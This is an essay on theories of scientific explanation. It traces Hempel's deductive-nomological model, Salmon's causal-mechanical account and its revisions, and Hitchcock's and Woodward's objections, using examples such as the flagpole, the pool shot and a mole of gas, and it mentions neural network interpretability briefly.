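# Causal mechanisms and non-causal explanation of complex systems: Salmon, Woodward and the case of neural networks

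## What the dispute over scientific explanation is about

The philosophical theory of scientific explanation concerns what it takes to explain why something happens, rather than only record that it does. *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a bird guide, which can describe a species accurately without explaining how it develops or behaves. Much of the argument since the middle of the twentieth century has been about whether an explanation has to name causes, and whether it also has to describe the mechanisms through which they work. Wesley Salmon (1925–2001), an American philosopher who worked on the subject for more than thirty years, held that it has to do both, but others disagree. Artificial neural networks are a new case in this dispute, because their developers can read every number inside them and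 still not know why they give the answers they do.

An everyday case described by Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, shows the difficulty. A mother leaves a lively baby in a carriage with the brakes locked, in a hall with a smooth, level floor. When she returns, the baby has rocked and bounced the carriage some way along the hall. Another mother, who knows some physics, suggests leaving the brakes off next time. The first mother tries this, and the carriage hardly moves. A record of every force the baby and carriage exerted on each other that afternoon would show that the forces cancelled. The mother who knows physics can give a much shorter explanation. With the brakes off and friction negligible, nothing outside pushes the baby and carriage sideways, so their total horizontal momentum stays at zero whatever the baby does, whereas locked brakes tie the carriage to the floor, and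 through the floor to the earth.

The complete record of what happened to the carriage covers only one baby on one afternoon. Without some general principle, it can't be used to determine whether a stronger baby would have moved the carriage further. The conservation law answers that question, though it gives no information about any particular kick. Salmon counted both the record and the law as legitimate explanations of why the carriage stayed put and thought neither intrinsically superior, a softer position than the one he was known for.

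Philosophers call what needs explaining the explanandum, and whatever explains it the explanans. One explanandum is that the carriage barely moved. Another is that the left front wheel was two centimetres from the wall at ten past three, which the conservation law does little to explain without the record.

### Hempel's model and where it fails

The two terms come from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, the paper from which most later work on the subject descends. They defined both as sentences: the explanandum is the sentence that describes the phenomenon, and the explanans is the set of sentences that account for it. An explanation, on their view, is an argument with this shape:

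- C₁, …, Cₖ (statements of particular conditions)
- L₁, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
- therefore E (the explanandum)

This is the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "by way of laws". It has four conditions. E must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include at least one general law without which E would not follow. They must be testable by observation or experiment, and they must be true.

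When you dip a mercury thermometer quickly into hot water, the column first drops, then climbs. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms too, and because it expands much more than glass does, the column rises. In this explanation, the conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube with mercury in it and that someone has put it in hot water. The laws are those of thermal expansion, together with a statement about how poorly glass conducts heat. Anyone who knew all this beforehand could have predicted the drop. Hempel and Oppenheim expected this, because they took explanation and prediction to have the same logical form and to differ only in whether the argument comes before or after the event.

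The model depends heavily on the notion of a law, which Hempel never managed to define to his own satisfaction. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, a chapter of his history of the debate, illustrated the problem with two statements: no sphere of gold has a mass above 100,000 kilograms, and no sphere of enriched uranium does. If both are true, physics explains why the uranium statement holds, because the critical mass is only a few kilograms, while the gold statement just happens to hold. The statements have the same grammatical form, but only the uranium statement supports a claim about what would happen if somebody tried to build such a sphere. The model needs some way to tell laws from accidental generalisations, because only laws explain.

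Hempel accepted talk of causes but thought it needed to be analyzed in terms of laws. In his view, someone who says that a knee hitting the desk tipped over the inkwell is tacitly claiming that some regularity links such knocks to such spills. By 1965 he also stated explicitly that some deductive-nomological explanations are not causal.

Two counterexamples did the most to undermine the deductive account of explanation. In the first, due to Sylvain Bromberger, a flagpole of height *h* stands on level ground with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow has length *s* = *h* / tan θ. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and the derivation seems to explain the shadow's length. But the height of the pole can also be deduced from the length of the shadow, since *h* = *s* tan θ. This deduction uses the same law, its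 premises are equally true and it is equally valid, yet hardly anyone would accept that the pole is ten metres tall because its shadow is ten metres long. According to Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, the asymmetry seems to arise because the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

The other example is Salmon's own argument, in which all males who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, John Jones is a male who has regularly taken them, and therefore John Jones has failed to get pregnant. The argument is sound, and its general premise has no more exceptions than many accepted laws. But it doesn't explain why Jones failed to get pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without the pills either. Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations", a remark reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

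So an argument can pass all of Hempel's tests and still fail to explain. The flagpole argument runs in the wrong direction, and the pill argument rests on a fact that makes no difference to the outcome. Neither argument cites the causes of its outcome, which supports the view that explaining an outcome means citing its causes, but doesn't prove it. A defender of Hempel can keep the demand for laws and look for a further, non-causal condition that rules out the bad arguments. Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, who hold that science explains by unifying many phenomena under few assumptions, took roughly this route. And even if these two arguments fail because they cite no causes, it doesn't follow that every good explanation must cite one.

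Salmon's first attempt at a repair used probabilities. A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a population A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). Among men, taking the pills leaves the probability of pregnancy at zero, so the pills are irrelevant to the explanation. But different causal arrangements can produce the same probabilities. A fall in air pressure makes a barometer drop and also brings on a storm. The drop and the storm are therefore correlated, but once one knows the pressure, the barometer adds nothing to the forecast. The same would be true if the barometer's drop caused the fall in pressure, which then caused the storm. The pattern of dependence is the same in both cases, though the barometer explains the storm only in the second. By the 1980s Salmon had concluded that statistical relevance relations are evidence of causes but on their own have "no explanatory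 force", as he put it in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*.

### Citing a cause and exhibiting a mechanism

The flagpole and the pills suggest only that every explanation of why something happens must cite causes, which we can call the causal requirement. After giving up on statistics alone, Salmon added the mechanism requirement, that an explanation must also exhibit the causal mechanism that produces the outcome. In a passage from his 1984 book quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, he allowed that people may be able to predict successfully without detailed knowledge of mechanisms, but called such knowledge "indispensable to the attainment of genuine scientific understanding".

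Medical research routinely separates the two requirements. Researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. If clearly more of the treated patients recover, the researchers have good evidence that the drug causes recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that such a trial can support this causal claim without elucidating the drug's "mechanism of action". If asked why the treated group did better, the researchers can answer "because of the drug", which cites a cause but no mechanism.

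The two sides dispute whether it is a satisfactory explanation. A defender of the mechanism requirement will say that the trial has established that the drug works, that this fact needs explaining, and that the explaining starts when someone finds out what the drug does in the body. An opponent can reply that this replaces the original question, why more of the treated patients recovered, with a further one, why the drug has its effect, and that leaving the second question open doesn't make an answer to the first defective. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but the defender can still insist that "because of the drug" is a shallow explanation. The dispute is then about how good the explanation is, and the defender is making a milder claim than that it isn't an explanation.

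Any explanation that meets the mechanism requirement also meets the causal requirement, since one can't show a causal mechanism without citing causes, but the reverse does not hold. If the drug trial does provide an explanation, the mechanism requirement is false, but the causal requirement is not refuted. A single good explanation that cites no causes would refute both.

An explanation also depends on where one looks for the causes. Suppose a penny is carrying an electric current. One can explain this by what led up to it, which is that somebody put the penny in a circuit and closed the switch. Salmon called this the etiological aspect of explanation. One can also explain the current by the inner workings that make it up, since electrons are free to move through the copper. This is the constitutive aspect. For a neural network, the training that shaped it belongs to the etiological aspect,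 and the computation it performs on a given input belongs to the constitutive aspect.

Constitutive explanation fits the causal requirement a little awkwardly. The parts of a mechanism act on one another causally, but most philosophers do not regard the relation between the parts and the whole as causal. Closing the switch causes the current, for example, whereas the drifting of the electrons is the current. A constitutive explanation therefore cites causes among the parts, but the relation between those parts and the explanandum is not causal. Salmon still counted this as causal explanation, as do most of those who have followed him on mechanisms.

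### Facts that explain and arguments that explain

Hempel and Salmon also disagreed about what sort of thing an explanation is. For Hempel, it is an argument showing that the explanandum was to be expected. Salmon called this an epistemic conception of explanation, a label that now covers any view on which explanations are representations, whether arguments, models or texts. Salmon himself held the ontic conception, which he adopted from Alberto Coffa. On this view, the facts in the world that are responsible for an event explain it, and to explain the event is to find how it fits in among them.

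Explaining an event can mean showing that it was to be expected or locating what was responsible for it, and these two views give different answers about improbable events. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated, and in only about a quarter of them. If a patient develops it, the untreated syphilis is surely the explanation. Yet a doctor who knew beforehand that the patient had untreated syphilis should have predicted that the patient would *not* get paresis. The paresis therefore has an explanation on the second view but not on the first. Salmon noticed that Hempel himself had wavered. Hempel's long 1965 essay opens by describing explanation in terms of what was to be expected, and closes by saying that science shows how phenomena "fit into a nomic nexus", a network of laws. Salmon was happy with the closing version, except that for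 causal explanation he wanted "causal" in place of "nomic".

Jinyeong Gim, in *The ontic-epistemic debates of explanation revisited*, traces the dispute's revival in this century to philosophers who work on mechanisms, and finds that the issues have changed since Hempel and Salmon. Cory Wright and Dingmar van Eck contend that the epistemic conception is "more or less the only game in town", partly because the ontic conception equates explanation with causation and so can't accommodate some explanations that matter to science. Michał Oleksowicz, in *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*, thinks that scientists need both ontic and epistemic norms.

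Whether explanations are facts or representations does not settle whether they must be causal. Someone can hold that explanations are representations and still insist that they represent causes, or even whole mechanisms. The choice does affect whether a complete record of a system's parts and interactions counts as an explanation. If the facts themselves explain, then the parts and their interactions contain everything that explains the system's behaviour, whether or not anyone can understand it. But if explanations are representations that people use to understand something, a record too long for anyone to follow is at best raw material for an explanation.

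Salmon's causal-mechanical account holds that to explain an event is to show the causal processes and interactions behind it. In *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, James Woodward called Salmon's book the most interesting general treatment of explanation since Hempel's, but objected that the account breaks down for systems with very many interacting parts. Woodward later held that to explain an outcome is to say what would change it, so an explanation must still be causal but need not trace processes. The new mechanists, who write mainly about biology and neuroscience, hold that we explain what a system does by showing how its organised parts produce it.

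Other philosophers reject even the causal requirement. Some point to explanations that rest on a mathematical fact. Others point to explanations by equilibrium, or to how systems with quite different small-scale make-up can behave alike on a large scale. Michael Strevens, among others, replies that every explanation of why something happens is causal, at least in an extended sense.

In neural network research, the closest counterpart to Salmon's programme is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal computations of a trained network. Its critics question whether a network has a single correct mechanism, and some researchers explain what networks do without tracing their components.

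## Salmon's view: to explain is to exhibit causal processes and interactions

Salmon's argument for the mechanism requirement begins with Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that knows every regularity in nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment, and can therefore calculate everything that has happened or will happen. Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, asked whether the demon could still learn anything. It would have nothing left to learn if explaining an event only meant deducing it from laws and conditions, but Salmon thought that it might still lack knowledge of "the mechanisms of production and propagation of structure in the world".

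Part of his reason was that we can deduce earlier events from later ones but can't explain them that way. The demon could deduce yesterday's eclipse from tomorrow's positions of the sun, moon and earth, but those positions don't explain it. People infer the past much more easily than the future, because tree rings, diaries and fossils hold traces of the past and nothing holds traces of the future. Yet people explain later events by earlier ones.

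Salmon also held that non-causal regularities "cry out to be explained" and can't explain anything until someone has explained them. Long before Newton, sailors knew that the tides varied with the position and phase of the moon. According to Salmon, they rightly believed that they did not understand why the tides ebb and flow, and understanding came when Newton supplied the gravitational link. The example supports the causal requirement better than the mechanism requirement, because Newton named the cause of the tides but described nothing that passes from the moon to the sea. Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, could fill that gap with a continuous interaction between a body and a gravitational field, but Newton offered no such account.

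Salmon's best case was the molecule, which many nineteenth-century scientists thought did not exist or treated as a useful fiction. One can work out how many molecules there are in a mole of gas, a standard chemical quantity, by watching smoke particles jiggle in the gas under a microscope. One can also pass a current through a solution of a silver salt and measure the charge that deposits a mole of silver, which is 96,487 coulombs. Dividing this by the charge of one electron, 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, gives about 6.02 × 10²³, which agrees with the number from the smoke particles. Salmon argued that without molecules and ions behind both results, the agreement would be as miraculous as California's grapes equalling Brazil's coffee beans in number. The French physicist Jean Perrin showed that thirteen different methods gave closely matching values, which convinced physicists around 1912, according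 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

This is a very good argument for believing in molecules, and it shows how much science can gain by looking for hidden mechanisms. But it doesn't show that every explanation has to describe such a mechanism.

### Marks, interactions and forks

To defend his view, Salmon had to say what a causal mechanism is without appealing to mysterious powers. David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that when we look for the connection between a cause and its effect, we find only that one follows the other. In his 1984 book, *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, Salmon answered that the connection is a continuous physical process from the cause to the effect.

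Salmon used "process" broadly, for anything that keeps some constancy of character along a path through space and time. A baseball in flight and a shadow sliding along the ground are both processes, but only the baseball carries causal influence, so he called it a causal process and the shadow a pseudo-process. If a pitcher scuffs the ball with sandpaper, the scuff stays on the ball all the way to the batter. A car's shadow changes shape when it passes over a signpost, but recovers its shape as soon as it has passed.

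Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, points out that the difference matters in physics. If you turn a laser quickly enough while pointing it at a distant enough wall, the spot on the wall will move faster than light. This doesn't violate relativity, because nobody can use the spot to send a message from one part of the wall to another.

Salmon made the test exact in 1984 by defining mark transmission. Suppose a process would keep a characteristic Q between points A and B if nothing interacted with it, and a single local interaction at A changes Q into Q′. The process transmits this mark to B if it shows Q′ at B and at every stage between, without further intervention. A causal process is one that *can* transmit a mark, whether or not it ever does. Salmon took the idea from Bertrand Russell's treatment of Zeno's paradox of the arrow, in which the arrow gets from A to B just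 by being at each point in between at the right moment. Likewise, a process transmits a mark just by having the mark at each point along the way, and no hidden power has to push it along.

A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and each undergoes a lasting change that would not have happened otherwise. When two cars collide, for example, both stay dented afterward. Two crossing light beams disturb each other where they overlap but then continue as before, so they intersect without interacting.

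Salmon needed a further notion for effects that have a common origin. Two siblings come down with mumps at the same time, though neither infected the other, because both had been at a party with a sick child. Let A and B be the two illnesses and C the party. Salmon, following his teacher Hans Reichenbach, called this pattern a conjunctive fork:

- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
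- C raises the probability of A and also that of B.

An example with invented numbers shows how the party produces the correlation. Suppose 10 per cent of sibling pairs go to the party, and each child has a 50 per cent chance of catching mumps if they go and a 1 per cent chance if they stay away. A child's overall chance of mumps is then 5.9 per cent. If the siblings' illnesses were independent, both would fall ill in about 0.35 per cent of pairs, but in this example both do in about 2.5 per cent. Once we know whether a pair went to the party, learning that one child is ill doesn't change the other's chance of mumps.

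In a collision, by contrast, the effects remain correlated even when we know that the collision took place. When a high-energy photon hits an electron, the two share the photon's energy. Suppose the photon has a 0.1 probability of leaving with some particular smaller energy, and the electron has a 0.1 probability of leaving with the remainder. Each outcome happens only if the other does, so the probability of both is 0.1; if the two were independent, it would be 0.01. Salmon called this pattern an interactive fork and used it to characterise causal interactions.

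On Salmon's account, an explanation has two stages. His example was a soldier who develops leukaemia after watching the Smokey atomic test at close range in 1957. The first stage is to collect the factors that are statistically relevant to the illness, such as the soldier's distance from the blast, the size of the blast and the type of shelter, together with the probabilities. The probabilities needn't be high. Eight cases were reported among 2,235 soldiers, so the illness was improbable even for those present, though more probable than for people in general. The second stage is to explain why those factors are relevant. Uranium nuclei split and emit gamma rays, which travel from the bomb to the soldier, and some of them alter cells in his body. The rays are causal processes, and their emission and their effect on the cells are causal interactions.

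Hempel's 1965 model of statistical explanation required the law to make the outcome highly probable, so it could not account for the soldier's illness. Even when a law met that condition, Hempel treated the question of why the law holds as separate. Salmon made the answer to that question part of the explanation of the event itself. He would therefore regard "because of the drug" as an incomplete answer in the drug trial, whereas on a view closer to Hempel's it can be a complete answer to the question about recovery.

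### Why Salmon gave up marks

Nancy Cartwright found a difficulty in an early version of the mark test. In her example, a rotating spotlight in the middle of a round building casts a white spot on the wall. Someone holds a red filter at the wall, and the spot turns red as it passes through. Normally it would then turn white again, as expected of a pseudo-process. But if someone else put a red lens on the spotlight a few nanoseconds earlier, the spot turns red at the filter and stays red, so it seems to transmit a mark.

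Salmon dealt with this by requiring that the spot would have stayed white if nobody had marked it at the wall. The 1984 definition therefore includes a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in circumstances that did not occur. Kitcher objected that the counterfactuals were now "the heart of the theory", and that Salmon could in principle dispense with processes and interactions altogether. This was a serious objection because Salmon wanted causation to be a physical fact independent of context, and people's judgements about what would have happened often depend on what they choose to hold fixed.

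Kitcher also gave a counterexample to the amended test. A vehicle on skis slides across an ice rink and casts a shadow. Someone throws an object so that it lands on the edge of the shadow and slides along at the same speed. This single local event changes the shadow's outline at once, and the change lasts. The outline would otherwise have kept its shape, so the shadow passes the test for a causal process. Salmon added a similar case, in which a branch dents the roof of a truck and the truck's shadow has a dented outline from then on.

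Salmon (1994), in *Causality without Counterfactuals*, gave up the mark test as a definition. He kept it as a practical way to trace processes, as researchers do with radioactive tracers, but now thought that the capacity to carry a mark was only a symptom of something else the process transmitted. Phil Dowe had already proposed that this was a conserved quantity. Dowe (1992), in *Wesley Salmon's Process Theory of Causality and the Conserved Quantity Theory*, argued that Salmon's theory was circular and too vague, among other faults, and suggested rebuilding it on that basis.

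### The theory of conserved quantities

A conserved quantity is one whose total in a closed system stays the same over time, such as momentum, electric charge or energy (counting mass as a form of energy). Salmon's definitions also use the physicists' term "world-line", which means an object's path through space and time. In the corrected form of 1997 they amount to this:

- **Causal interaction:** world-lines intersect, and the intersection involves an exchange of a conserved quantity.
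- **Causal process:** the world-line of an object that transmits a nonzero amount of a conserved quantity at every moment of its history.
- **Transmission:** a process transmits a conserved quantity between A and B if and only if it has a fixed amount of that quantity at A, at B and at every stage between them, with no interactions between A and B that exchange that quantity.

The word "nonzero" excludes shadows, which could otherwise be said to have an unchanging electric charge of zero. In 1994 Salmon wrote of transmission "from A to B", which implied a direction he hadn't intended. He also preferred invariant quantities, which have the same value for all observers, however they are moving. Electric charge is both invariant and conserved. Momentum is conserved but not invariant, since a moving train has zero momentum as measured by its passengers but not as measured from the platform. By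 1997 Salmon had adopted conserved quantities instead, as Dowe had wanted.

A spot of light crossing a wall has energy at every point on its route, because each patch of wall absorbs some of the light that falls on it. But the lamp supplies each patch separately, so exchanges of energy take place all along the route, and the spot transmits nothing. A pulse of light travelling from the lamp to the wall carries a fixed amount of energy, if one ignores the air. The pulse is therefore a causal process, and its absorption by the wall is a causal interaction. These classifications don't depend on what would have happened if someone had inserted a filter.

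Strictly applied, the definition of transmission makes everyday processes very short. A baseball exchanges momentum with air molecules all the way from the bat to the window, so its flight counts as a long chain of processes. Salmon was willing to ignore exchanges too small to matter for the purpose at hand. He also used momentum to explain why the ball broke the window rather than a nitrogen molecule that struck the pane at almost the same instant. The glass and the ball together have about as much momentum after the collision as the ball had before it, and the molecule had almost none.

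Salmon and Dowe continued to disagree about whether a causal process must transmit a conserved quantity. Dowe held that an object only has to possess one, and that the spot of light doesn't qualify because the energy belongs to the wall. Salmon replied by combining the patches of wall, each only for the moment when it is lit. This combination has energy at every moment and follows a continuous path, but it is no more a causal process than the spot is. Dowe answered that it isn't a genuine object, and compared it to a supposed thing that is a coin in his pocket for a while, then a red pen on his desk, then his watch.

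Salmon pointed out that the coin-pen-watch jumps about in space, while the lit patches do not. To exclude the patches, Dowe has to assume that we already know when something at one time is the same object as something at another, which can be hard to determine. A human body replaces its cells, and a boat may keep none of its original planks. When two identical particles collide and recoil, physics gives no way even in principle to tell which is which afterwards. Salmon thought that his own analysis of transmission was better than an unanalysed notion of identity, and it does give a clear reason for excluding the lit patches. But his definition of a causal process also refers to "an object", so it doesn't entirely avoid the question of identity.

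Hitchcock tested the theory with a shadow moving over a uniformly charged metal plate. The shaded area always contains the same amount of charge, and nothing has to replenish it. Salmon replied that shadows don't have charge. He added that if we count the shaded part of the plate as the object, conservation requires the charges of overlapping processes to add up. The charge on the plate doesn't rise when the shadow arrives or fall when it leaves, so the shadow brings no charge with it.

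Hitchcock also raised a worry about circularity, which is harder to answer. A conserved quantity stays constant in a closed system, and a closed system seems to be one that has no causal interactions with anything outside it. If so, Salmon has defined causal interaction using a concept that presupposes it. Salmon had tried in 1994 to avoid such trouble by saying that a conserved quantity is simply one that does not change. But the momentum of a ball changes when something hits it, so he still needs a way to identify the systems whose totals stay constant.

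### The chalk on the cue ball

Hitchcock's main objection would stand even if all these definitions were perfect. In a game of pool, the cue ball, the eight ball and a corner pocket lie in a straight line. The player chalks her cue with blue chalk and strikes the cue ball, which picks up a blue spot, rolls into the eight ball and knocks it into the pocket. The momentum of the cue ball helps to explain why the eight ball went in, and the blue spot doesn't. Hitchcock's argument runs as follows:

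1. On Salmon's account, one explains the eight ball's fall by placing it in the network of causal processes and interactions that led to it.
2. The network consists of the stroke of the cue, the rolling cue ball, its collision with the eight ball, and the rolling eight ball.
3. The cue ball qualifies as a causal process because it transmits some mark, and for this purpose one mark is as good as another.
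4. It transmits both the blue spot and the momentum that it got from the cue.
5. The momentum is relevant to the eight ball's fall and the blue spot is not.
6. Therefore, placing the fall in the network does not show which features of the cue ball explain it.

Changing from marks to conserved quantities doesn't help much. Chalk marks no longer define the process, but the ball transmits angular momentum and electric charge as well as linear momentum. Only the linear momentum matters in Hitchcock's example. Salmon had rejected Hempel's account because it let irrelevant facts into explanations, but his own account had the same fault. When John Jones swallows his birth control pills, genuine causal processes and interactions take place in his body, but they don't explain why he doesn't become pregnant.

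Salmon accepted the criticism and compared his network to a map of telephone lines, which shows who is connected to whom but not what messages they exchange. He still thought the network could rule out bad explanations. For example, suppose that on days when a businesswoman takes the seven o'clock bus, she finds fresh coffee and a visiting colleague at her office. Taking the early bus is correlated with both, so statistically it could look like their common cause, but no causal process runs from her catching the bus to the brewing of the coffee. The real common cause is an appointment that her secretary made by telephone the day before. Likewise, if a bullet shatters a window just before a baseball gets there, the ball doesn't explain the breakage because it never touches the pane.

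Salmon now said that statistical relevance has to supply what the map leaves out. In his view, relations of statistical relevance "lack explanatory import" without connecting causal processes, and the processes also lack it without statistical relevance. He admitted that he had stressed the need for processes "to the virtual neglect" of the need for relevance. He also readmitted counterfactuals, but based them on frequencies that anyone can check, often by controlled experiment. For example, if windows in otherwise similar conditions never break unless something like a baseball hits them, one may say that a window broken by a baseball would not have broken without it.

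### Whether the combination is enough

The combined account correctly treats the chalk as irrelevant in the original pool shot, because among shots with the same momentum, the eight ball goes in just as often with a clean cue ball as with a chalky one. It also rules out Jones's pills, as statistical relevance alone had already done.

Suppose a player chalks her cue before every hard shot and never before a soft one, and only hard shots reach the pocket. In her record, chalk and momentum predict success equally well. The same ball carries both and receives them at the same instant, so neither the process nor the order of events distinguishes them. Salmon required checking whether some further factor changes the probabilities, but her record has no hard shots without chalk for comparison. Other players' records might include some, though this isn't guaranteed.

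The obvious test is to take a hard shot with a clean cue, and Salmon approved of such experiments. But the result is informative only if cleaning the cue changes nothing else that affects the shot. That condition is itself about causes, and one can't read it off a table of frequencies or a map of processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when different causal arrangements produce the same statistics, as with the barometer and the storm, there is no reason to expect that Salmon's processes will always distinguish between them.

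Salmon could appeal here to the conservation of momentum, which lets us calculate the eight ball's motion from the cue ball's without mentioning chalk. That is a good answer for pool, where the outcome is itself a change in momentum. It doesn't work for contraception, because no conservation law governs taking a pill or becoming pregnant.

Even if Hitchcock's objection succeeds completely, it shows only that exhibiting the processes is not enough for an explanation. An opponent of the mechanism requirement has to show that an explanation can do without them, and the objection leaves that open. Hitchcock himself thought that physical processes and probabilities might together make up causal relevance. Later, in *Causal Processes and Interactions* (2004), he credited Salmon with "extraordinary clarity" about what processes are, but thought that philosophers had paid very little attention to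 what processes are good for.

Absences are a more direct problem for the requirement. Salmon's own explanation of why Jones did not become pregnant is that he has no ovaries and no uterus, so the necessary meeting of sperm and egg can't take place in his body. This is surely correct, but it cites an interaction that never happens. Dowe considers someone who does not throw a rock at a window. The window would have broken if the person had thrown the rock, but no process runs from the not-throwing to the window, so on Dowe's theory the not-throwing doesn't cause anything. A defender of processes can say that "he has no uterus" is shorthand for a description of the processes that do occur in Jones's body. But a full description of those processes would explain why he did not become pregnant only to someone who knew what pregnancy requires and could see that it was missing.

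Salmon expected his theory to hold in the natural sciences, including biology but not quantum mechanics, and was "not confident" that it suited psychology and the social sciences. He wrote this in a paper published in 2002, after his death, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

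## Woodward's objections to Salmon's account of complex systems

Most of Salmon's examples involve only a few kinds of object, such as a ball and a window. In his 1989 paper on Salmon's book, Woodward agreed that the account suits simple physical systems like these, but doubted that it could work for systems in which a vast number of processes interact. His main example was a container of gas.

### A mole of gas

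Suppose one mole of gas at 273 K (0 °C) fills a 22.4-litre container and then expands to 44.8 litres at constant temperature. Its pressure falls from about 101 kilopascals, roughly atmospheric pressure, to about 51. The shortest explanation is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, where *P* is pressure, *V* volume, *n* the number of moles, *T* temperature and *R* a constant. With *n* and *T* fixed, doubling *V* halves *P*. Salmon recalled that in 1984 he had thought such a law could explain something only if the law itself had a causal explanation. He relied on kinetic theory to explain the gas law. Kinetic theory treats a gas as moving molecules, which are causal processes, and their collisions are causal interactions.

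But a mole contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and in a gas like nitrogen at this pressure each one collides several billion times a second. That is more than 10³³ collisions a second, too many for anyone to trace. Woodward dismissed as trivial the easier explanation that the gas consists of molecules, that they collide in accordance with Newton's laws, and that the behaviour of the gas somehow results. One could indeed say the same if the pressure had fallen by a third.

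Textbooks explain the pressure of a gas by deriving it from the average motion of the molecules, without tracing each one. The simplest derivation ignores collisions between molecules and considers one molecule of mass *m* bouncing back and forth in a box of length *L*. If it moves towards one wall at speed *u*, it hits that wall every 2*L*/*u* seconds and delivers momentum 2*mu* each time, so it exerts an average force of *mu*²/*L*. Adding up the forces from *N* molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives *P* = *Nm*⟨*u*²⟩/*V*, where *V* is the volume of the box and ⟨*u*²⟩ is the average of *u*² over all the molecules. The temperature fixes this average, so doubling the volume at constant temperature halves the pressure.

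The fuller treatment that Woodward described begins with general assumptions about the spread of molecular velocities and the forces in collisions. From these, physicists derive and solve the Maxwell-Boltzmann transport equation, which describes the gas as a whole, and then show that the gas law follows. They do not use any molecule's actual path in the calculation.

Woodward pointed out that physicists leave out causally relevant detail here because they want an equation they can solve and a result that applies to more than one sample. What people can derive thus affects what the explanation contains, which fits badly with Salmon's ontic conception. Woodward asked how much detail Salmon required, and on what grounds Salmon could reject the trivial explanation while accepting the textbook one. A defender of the ontic conception can reply that solvability limits which explanations people can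 give, but not which facts explain. This seems right about solvability, but it doesn't address generality.

Even if Laplace's demon traced every molecule, the trace would still omit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that a great many other sets of trajectories would have led to the same final pressure. Exceptions are possible but extremely rare. If each molecule is equally likely to be in either half of the larger container, the number in one half will typically differ from half the total by about one part in a trillion. The chance of finding all of them in one chosen half is about 1 in 10 to the power of 1.8 × 10²³. The textbook treatment shows that the fall in pressure hardly depended on the exact path of each molecule, which the trace alone doesn't show.

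This is a better objection than the objection that tracing is impossible, because even unlimited computing power wouldn't add the missing information to the trace. However, it doesn't show that an explanation can do without mechanisms altogether, since the textbook still explains the pressure by molecules hitting the walls. The gas example refutes the demand that an explanation follow the particular processes that produced the outcome, but not the weaker demand that it describe the kind of process at work.

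### How much detail Salmon required

Woodward expected Salmon to reply that a full causal account is an ideal which real explanations only approach. Salmon later adopted a version of this idea from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton imagined an "ideal explanatory text" for each event, which would set out every causal and lawful connection relevant to it, at every level of detail. Nobody needs to write the whole text. Scientists fill in the parts that interest them, but what belongs in the text is an objective matter. The position of the planets at John F. Kennedy's birth doesn't help to explain the date of his assassination, because it appears nowhere in the ideal text.

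On this view the textbook derivation is a legitimate explanation because it supplies part of the ideal text. Woodward worried that such ideals seem to imply that the best way to improve the derivation is to add details about particular molecules, even if it loses its generality. Railton's text avoids this implication because it contains general laws and their derivations as well as individual processes. But it then includes much more than Salmon's processes and interactions, and an ideal that includes general derivations as well as traces gives no reason to think that tracing is what makes an explanation good.

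In 1997, replying to Dowe and Hitchcock rather than to Woodward, Salmon wrote that practical considerations "determine the level of analysis". He therefore ignored the small exchanges of momentum between a baseball and the air. Where they matter, as when a spinning ball curves, he would treat the collisions statistically, without describing individual trajectories. This directly answers the complaint that nobody can trace 6 × 10²³ molecules, because Salmon no longer requires it. But he gave no rule for when a coarse description still exhibits a mechanism. If practical purposes decide that too, someone who only wants to know how large a tank to buy may stop at the gas law.

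A footnote in Woodward's paper makes this problem worse. A sample of gas can carry a mark. For example, if you warm it in an insulated container, it stays warm. In a given state it also has a definite probability of exerting a certain pressure, and it is continuous in space and time unless one looks too closely. Woodward asked why, in that case, the gas isn't a causal process. Salmon seemed willing to count a subject in a psychology experiment, with a definite probability of responding in a certain way, as a causal process, although this description doesn't include any mechanism inside the subject.

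The question becomes clearer under Salmon's later definitions. If the mole of gas expands slowly against a piston, it does about 1.6 kilojoules of work on the piston and absorbs the same amount of heat from its surroundings. Both are exchanges of energy, a conserved quantity, so both should count as causal interactions of the gas as a whole. Salmon could answer that the gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature at a single moment, and so doesn't describe a process even if the gas is one. That's a fair point about the law alone, but one can describe the whole expansion, including the piston and the heat, without mentioning molecules. If Salmon accepts this description as a causal explanation, he has to allow causal explanations that leave out the molecular mechanism. If he rejects it, he is demanding something more fundamental than his definitions of process and interaction require.

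### Patterns that hold across different mechanisms

Woodward thought that the same difficulty affected much of biology and psychology. Ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations to describe how the number of prey, *x*, and the number of predators, *y*, change over time:

- d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *bxy*
- d*y*/d*t* = *cxy* − *dy*

Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive constants. Prey multiply when left alone, predators die off without food, and encounters, which occur at a rate proportional to *xy*, reduce the prey and feed the predators. In this model the two populations rise and fall in cycles, with the predators lagging behind the prey. The equations simplify considerably, but ecologists can apply them to animals that hunt, hide and digest in very different ways.

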